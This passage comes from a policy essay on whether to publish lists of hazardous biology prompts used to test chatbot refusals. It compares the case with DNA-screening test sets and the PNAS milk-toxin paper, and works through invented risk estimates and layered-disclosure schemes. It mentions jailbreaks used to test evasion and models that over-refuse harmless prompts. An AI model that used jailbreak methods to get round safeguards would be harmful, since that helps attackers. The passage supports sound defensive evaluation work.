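The two publishers together flagged about one paper in 2,900, although the US was spending billions of dollars on biodefence research, much of it on the kind of work the committee had in mind. Perhaps very little of this research was dangerous, or perhaps the reviewers missed some that was. Either could explain the low rate, so the benefit of publishing the list is uncertain too.

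Rappert studied reviewers, not attackers, so his figures don't show whether the list ever gave anyone a harmful idea. Other authors have repeated the list openly for two decades, which suggests that specialists see little danger in it. This supports publishing the broad subjects of a refusal set, as Marshall and colleagues did with BioTIER's themes. It is much weaker support for publishing several paragraphs of background on a particular procedure.

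### The milk paper

Fink's committee wanted journals, not governments, to decide whether a paper was too dangerous to print. In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had to decide this about a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University, which modeled mathematically what would happen if terrorists put a toxin into the US milk supply. According to McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*, they identified vulnerable parts of the dairy industry and estimated how much toxin an attack would need. The paper disclosed more than a question would, but it was mainly about where the danger lay.

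Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asked PNAS not to publish it. BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online* reports that the journal held the paper back for four weeks, then published it on June 28 without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the president of the Academy, defended the decision in an editorial, *Modeling Attacks on the Food Supply*, arguing that publishing such analysis could make the country safer.

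The health department still disagreed. Its spokesman told CBS News that the consequences "could be dire" and that his department, not the Academy, would have to deal with them. This complaint is fair, and it also applies to question lists, because the research group that publishes a list gets the credit while other people would have to deal with an attack.

Other critics thought the paper was wrong rather than too informative. A response hosted by the Federation of American Scientists described it as "not a roadmap" but a mathematical model built on a thin assumption about what terrorists can do. Wein had assumed that terrorists could make enough of the toxin, arguably the hardest part. If these critics were right, the paper gave an attacker little practical help, but it could still have attracted one by making the attack look easier than it was, as the warnings Zawahiri described may have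 done.

The delay did little to keep the idea secret. Wein had already described the scenario in the *New York Times* in May, and journalists had copies of the paper. The National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* describes the delay as adding to the controversy, so the government's objection probably brought the paper more readers. Officials might have achieved more by raising their concerns before Wein wrote for a newspaper. The best reason to wait would have been to give the dairies time to fix problems, but four weeks gave them little.

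No attack of this kind is known to have happened in the 21 years since publication. As with WMDP, this is weak evidence that publication was safe, although the period is much longer. Even if publication had doubled the risk of an attack from 1% to 2% a year, there would still be a 65% chance of no attack in 21 years.

### Test sets for DNA screening

The closest parallel to a refusal set comes from companies that make DNA to order. They use software to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and developers need test sequences to find out whether the software works. The two problems match in several ways:

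| DNA screening | Chatbot safeguards |
|---|---|
| A customer orders a sequence | A user sends a request |
| Software flags dangerous orders | A model or classifier refuses dangerous requests |
| Harmless sequences test for false alarms | Harmless prompts test for over-refusal |
| Developers may fit their software to the test | Developers may train a model on the test |
| Disguised sequences test for evasion | Jailbreaks test for evasion |

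In November 2022 an international group of DNA companies, software developers, regulators and biosecurity experts met online to discuss sharing their tests. *Workshop Report* (Beal, Carter and colleagues, 2022) describes many private test sets and little sharing. An industry consortium used two test sets when admitting new members, but both were badly out of date. The participants generally supported building shared tests of sequences that governments already control. They also wanted harmless sequences in the tests, because people who see too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

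The participants thought developers could reduce the risk from test material by using publicly recorded sequences with a well-established role in disease. They worried more about sequences that experts had identified as risky but that were poorly documented or came from unregulated organisms. An attacker can look up a regulated pathogen but may not be able to reproduce an expert's judgement about an obscure one.

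Tests of evasion were the other main concern. The participants saw little danger in testing for the most common tricks, because they are widespread and defences exist, or for the most advanced methods, because hardly anyone can use them. The hazard is greatest for methods in between, which many screening tools can't yet catch but an attacker could use if somebody made them easier.

Preventing contamination can sometimes make a test more hazardous. A program that produces new disguised sequences at random would make a good test, because developers couldn't memorise the answers, but it could also greatly reduce the skill an attacker needs. A program that writes new jailbreaks for dangerous questions would have the same advantage and the same problem.

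Beal and colleagues recommend keeping the shared tests private until someone has assessed the hazards, then making them as widely accessible as possible. They want advice from pathogen experts and people at the frontiers of biology, many of whom would never see a private set. The groups that withhold refusal sets could adopt the same rule, but most have set neither a date nor a condition for release.

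The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) later published its own test set, which it built from the government's screening recommendations and sent to developers of screening tools for testing and feedback. The main file identifies each sequence only by a number, so developers can run the test without seeing the expected results. The material isn't secret, though, because NIST also published a second file that labels and describes every sequence, and anyone can download both.

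*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening*, by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, used the set to study how well several tools performed. Its authors include Beal and developers of screening tools, so some of the people who had discussed the hazards in 2022 also worked on the public test. The files have been public only since May 2025, which is too short a time to learn much about misuse.

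NIST's decision is a good precedent for publishing refusal prompts based on official lists and public databases, even with labels that separate dangerous items from harmless ones. It is a weaker precedent for publishing a specialist's own questions, because NIST designed its set to assess baseline screening and its descriptions come from existing databases. A biologist's question about why a procedure keeps failing may have no such public source, which would make it more like the obscure sequences that worried the workshop's participants.

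## How can the hazard of a particular list be judged?

A clerk's compilation of official documents and a biologist's notes on why a procedure keeps failing can both look like a list of weapons-related questions. Anyone deciding whether to release a list needs to tell them apart, and one way is to estimate how much harm publication would add.

### Estimating the added harm

Publishing a list causes an attack only if several things happen in turn. A malicious person has to read the list, learn something new and useful from it, get a usable answer, and succeed because of that answer. Multiplying these together with the size of the harm gives an average:

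added harm = R × k × a × s × D

The table defines the factors and gives them invented values for three situations.

| Factor | Older chatbots | Better chatbots | Better chatbots that also write questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: malicious people who read the list | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| k: chance that it tells one of them something new and useful | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| a: chance that this person then gets a usable answer | 30% | 90% | 90% |
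| s: amount by which the answer raises the chance of a successful attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| D: deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Average added deaths** | **0.6** | **1.8** | **0.36** |

An average of 0.6 deaths here means a chance of about 1 in 17,000 that the list leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The factor s counts only the *increase* in the chance of success, because the list adds no harm if the attacker would have succeeded without it.

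Better chatbots triple the estimate by raising a. If they also write similar questions, a reader has less to learn from the list, so k falls. The estimate ends up lower than it started only if k falls by more than two-thirds. If machine-written questions only halved k, the estimate would be 0.9, still higher than with the older chatbots. Better chatbots may also raise s by helping with the laboratory work, but the one large trial with novices was too small to settle whether they do.

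### How uncertain the estimate is

Someone else could defend very different numbers. These ranges are also invented, but none of them seems absurd:

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| k | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| a | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| s | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Multiplying all the low values gives six millionths of a death, and multiplying all the high values gives 95,000 deaths. The values are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the range still spans a factor of about 100,000.

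Researchers know most about a, although BioTIER measures only how readily chatbots answer. Knowing a exactly would narrow the overall range by only about 6%. Nobody seems to have measured k for any refusal set, and nobody can run a realistic experiment on s.

The formula is a poor way to decide whether a list is "safe" in absolute terms, because a determined author can get almost any result from it. It works better for comparing two lists on similar subjects. Such lists would probably attract similar readers and lead to similar attacks, so R and D largely cancel, and the comparison depends mainly on what people would learn from each list.

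### Putting the benefit on the same scale

Publishing a list could also prevent attacks by helping developers train models to refuse more reliably. In one respect, this benefit reaches further than the harm, because it affects every malicious person who uses a chatbot, including those who never see the list.

Suppose there are 1,000 such people, each with a 5% chance of thinking of a dangerous question unaided, and publication lowers their chance of getting a usable answer by four percentage points. With the same s and D as before, the average number of deaths prevented is:

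1,000 × 5% × 4% × (1 in 10,000) × 10,000 = 2

That is slightly more than the 1.8 deaths added in the second situation above. The factors s and D appear on both sides, so changing them doesn't affect which side is larger, which helps because they are the two most uncertain factors. The cancellation is only approximate, though, since someone with an expert's question may be more likely to succeed than someone who thought of their own.

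The four-point fall is the weakest assumption. The results from Marshall and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can choose among models is limited mainly by the most lenient one. If that model's developer ignores the published list, the fall is close to zero for such an attacker. Publication prevents attacks only if the developers of lenient models want to refuse these requests and lack the prompts they need to do so. Developers who could get the list through gated access shouldn't count towards the benefit of publication either, because they don't need the list to be public.

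Reducing over-refusal is a separate benefit that is hard to express in deaths. If better training spared 10,000 scientists one wrongly refused request a month, and each refusal wasted ten minutes, they would save 20,000 hours a year, or about 11 full-time jobs. However, a developer may not need the hazardous prompts to reduce over-refusal. Most of the harmless BioTIER prompts that the two most over-cautious models refused were written to lie close to the boundary. Publishing these harmless prompts would show developers where models are too strict, while revealing much less to an attacker than the hazardous prompts would.

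### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) is the most useful general account of this balance, though it predates modern chatbots. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the delay used arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that the critics had borrowed these conclusions without checking whether the same conditions held for AI.

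Their framework has two main factors on the attackers' side. "Counterfactual possession" is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. "Absorption and application capacity" is whether they would read it, understand it and have what they need to use it. These factors correspond roughly to k, a and s in the formula.

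Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A chatbot that answers a list's questions extends this zone to less capable people, who couldn't have found the answers alone. The zone loses its most capable people if a chatbot can write good questions, because they can then get the questions without the list. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because states that spread disinformation may not need published research, but many less capable groups do.

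The framework's factors for defenders are whether they already know about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread. A company can retrain a chatbot that runs on its own computers and give every user the new version at once, much as a website's owner can fix a bug. Copies of open-weight models are more like the locks in another of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and there was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the whole system, building by building.

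Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that most of it is already in the literature. They would rather a researcher asked, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sensible for lists that other groups might publish later, since otherwise each group could use the others as an excuse. It is less convincing for questions that are already public, because an estimate of added harm has to take their availability into account.

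Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They had in mind tools such as text generators, so this is weak evidence about question lists. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, so the time scientists save when models refuse fewer harmless requests has to be added separately.

### Releasing a list in layers

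A group that finds the full list too dangerous can still publish part of it. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the available forms of disclosure, because a paper's basic insight, its code and its finished tools help different people. The same is true of the layers of a prompt set:

| Layer | What an attacker could gain | What defenders could gain | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Broad subjects, usually already public | A check on what the test covers | Publish |
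| Sanitised examples | Little, if someone removes revealing premises as well as names | A sense of difficulty and relevance | Publish a few |
| Full hazardous prompts | Anything the questions reveal | Training material and a check for mistakes | Depends on the estimate |
| Results by theme | The location of gaps in safeguards | A reason to fix them | Publish broad results now and specific gaps later |

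Some organizations already follow this pattern. NTI (2026), a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group that will compare published taxonomies and terminology but will not request or exchange any benchmark content. Under the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, members would generally publish a test's subject, broad methods and main results, and one example question with hazardous details removed. They would discuss full threat models only in trusted networks and share private datasets only with developers, evaluators or security officials who need them for a decision.

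Blacking out names isn't enough to sanitise an example. In "Why does the ▇▇▇▇ crack at step ▇▇▇▇ when the kitchen is warm?", a reader can't tell what cracks but still learns that warmth matters. If the author has published the taxonomy, the question's theme may reveal what cracks. A better example would come from a harmless procedure of similar difficulty or would leave out the premise.

STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, relies heavily on example test items. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, industry and elsewhere. They ask developers to state the number of test items, explain how they made the grading criteria and checked their quality, and print at least one item with a sample answer. Developers may redact major parts of the item if readers can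 still see how complex the task is. For full marks, they must also say whether the item is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance. None of the criteria requires developers to publish every item.

A developer can leave out other hazardous details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. As examples of hazards, McCaslin and colleagues mention detailed information about acquiring weapons, completing critical parts of an attack, or specific pathogens when the facts aren't widely known. They don't include questions without answers among these examples, but they leave developers to judge other cases.

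This condition would improve on a phrase such as "for safety reasons", because somebody outside the organisation would have seen what it withheld. It also looks practical, since several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). But a statement from one sympathetic institute is a modest safeguard, especially when the same few specialists advise everybody. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test could still get full marks.

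The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, wants companies to use the same tests. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, and how often they block harmless prompts. This would address a problem described in GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*: companies' results are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

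The summary of the June recommendations doesn't specify who should hold the prompts. They could be "shared" without being made public if an independent tester ran the same private prompts on every company's models. SecureBio already runs private tests for developers in this way, and marks them with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help show whether a copy has leaked.

Results broken down by category can expose weaknesses like the one in BioTIER's unnamed theme. The Frontier Model Forum suggests keeping specific weaknesses private until the developer has fixed them or a preset time has passed, for example 12 months. With a 12-month limit, Marshall and colleagues could name the theme by July 2027 even if some models still answered questions on it. A fixed date prevents a slow developer from keeping the weakness secret indefinitely.

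### Can questions have security levels?

Researchers have proposed a formal grading system for a related kind of material. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
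| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | How certain animal viruses spread to new hosts, survive or escape detection | Checks on the user's identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
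| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Screening before access |

The levels would apply only to new data, because nobody can take back what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues cite some evidence that controlling data works. Two biological AI models performed worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training, and one of the models improved after further training on viruses that infect humans. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the levels themselves as hypotheses that need more testing.

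The BDL grades don't transfer directly to questions. Training a biological model on a few hundred unanswered questions would barely improve it, so nearly every refusal set would be graded BDL-0, even one that was very useful to a human attacker. Researchers can test a data grade by removing the data and measuring how much worse the model performs. The equivalent test for a question list would compare volunteers who were given the list with volunteers who weren't. That would be slower and more expensive, and safe only with a harmless substitute.

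Some of the controls would transfer well to prompt sets. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where scientists bring their programs to the data and take away only approved results. A developer could similarly bring a model to a private prompt set and take away only the scores. Watermarks, hidden marks unique to each copy, could help an owner trace a leak. The owner of a prompt set could create them by varying the wording slightly for each recipient.

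Bloomfield and colleagues also want the system to have clear rules, a neutral body to apply them, a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. A researcher who asks for a private prompt set today usually has none of these, and the people who wrote the set often decide whether to share it. But such a system would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund the research environments so that small laboratories can afford to comply, and a benchmark with a few hundred questions may not justify a separate system.

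### Two invented lists

Suppose one group has written 400 prompts by putting the names of organisms and toxins from public control lists into standard requests. Another has collected 60 questions from specialists about problems they met in the laboratory and never published. Neither list has answers. Invented numbers again show how the estimate would treat them:

| Factor | Control-list prompts | Troubleshooting questions |
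|---|---|---|
| R: malicious readers | 20 | 20 |
| k: chance of learning something new and useful | 1% | 30% |
| a: chance of a usable answer | 90% | 50% |
| s: added chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| D: deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Average added deaths** | **0.18** | **6** |

The estimated hazard of the troubleshooting list is about 33 times that of the other list, although the troubleshooting list is much shorter. Chatbots may be worse at answering troubleshooting questions, because the solutions might not appear in the models' training data. But even if a were only 10%, the estimate would be 1.2, still nearly seven times as high as for the other list.

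The first group could probably publish its prompts. The prompts would still carry a small attention hazard, and the group should leave out any results that show which ones get past particular safeguards. The benefit would also be small, since a developer could compile a similar set in a few days, but publication would spare small developers that work and let outsiders check the prompts for mistakes.

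The second group has better reason to keep its questions private, while publishing a broad description of what they cover and offering to test other people's models. That advice depends mostly on k. If k were 1%, the estimate for the troubleshooting questions would fall to 0.2, almost the same as the estimate for the control-list prompts.

The group could get some evidence about k before deciding. In a secure setting, it could give several chatbots only the general goal, ask them what is likely to go wrong, and have specialists who didn't write the list compare the answers with the list. Suppose the chatbots produced 54 of the 60 questions. If those 54 were near the top of a short list, publishing them would add little, and the group could withhold the other six. If they were scattered among 5,000 others, the experts' selection would still be worth protecting. The group would have to repeat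 the test as chatbots improved, and could release more questions once a beginner could easily get them elsewhere.
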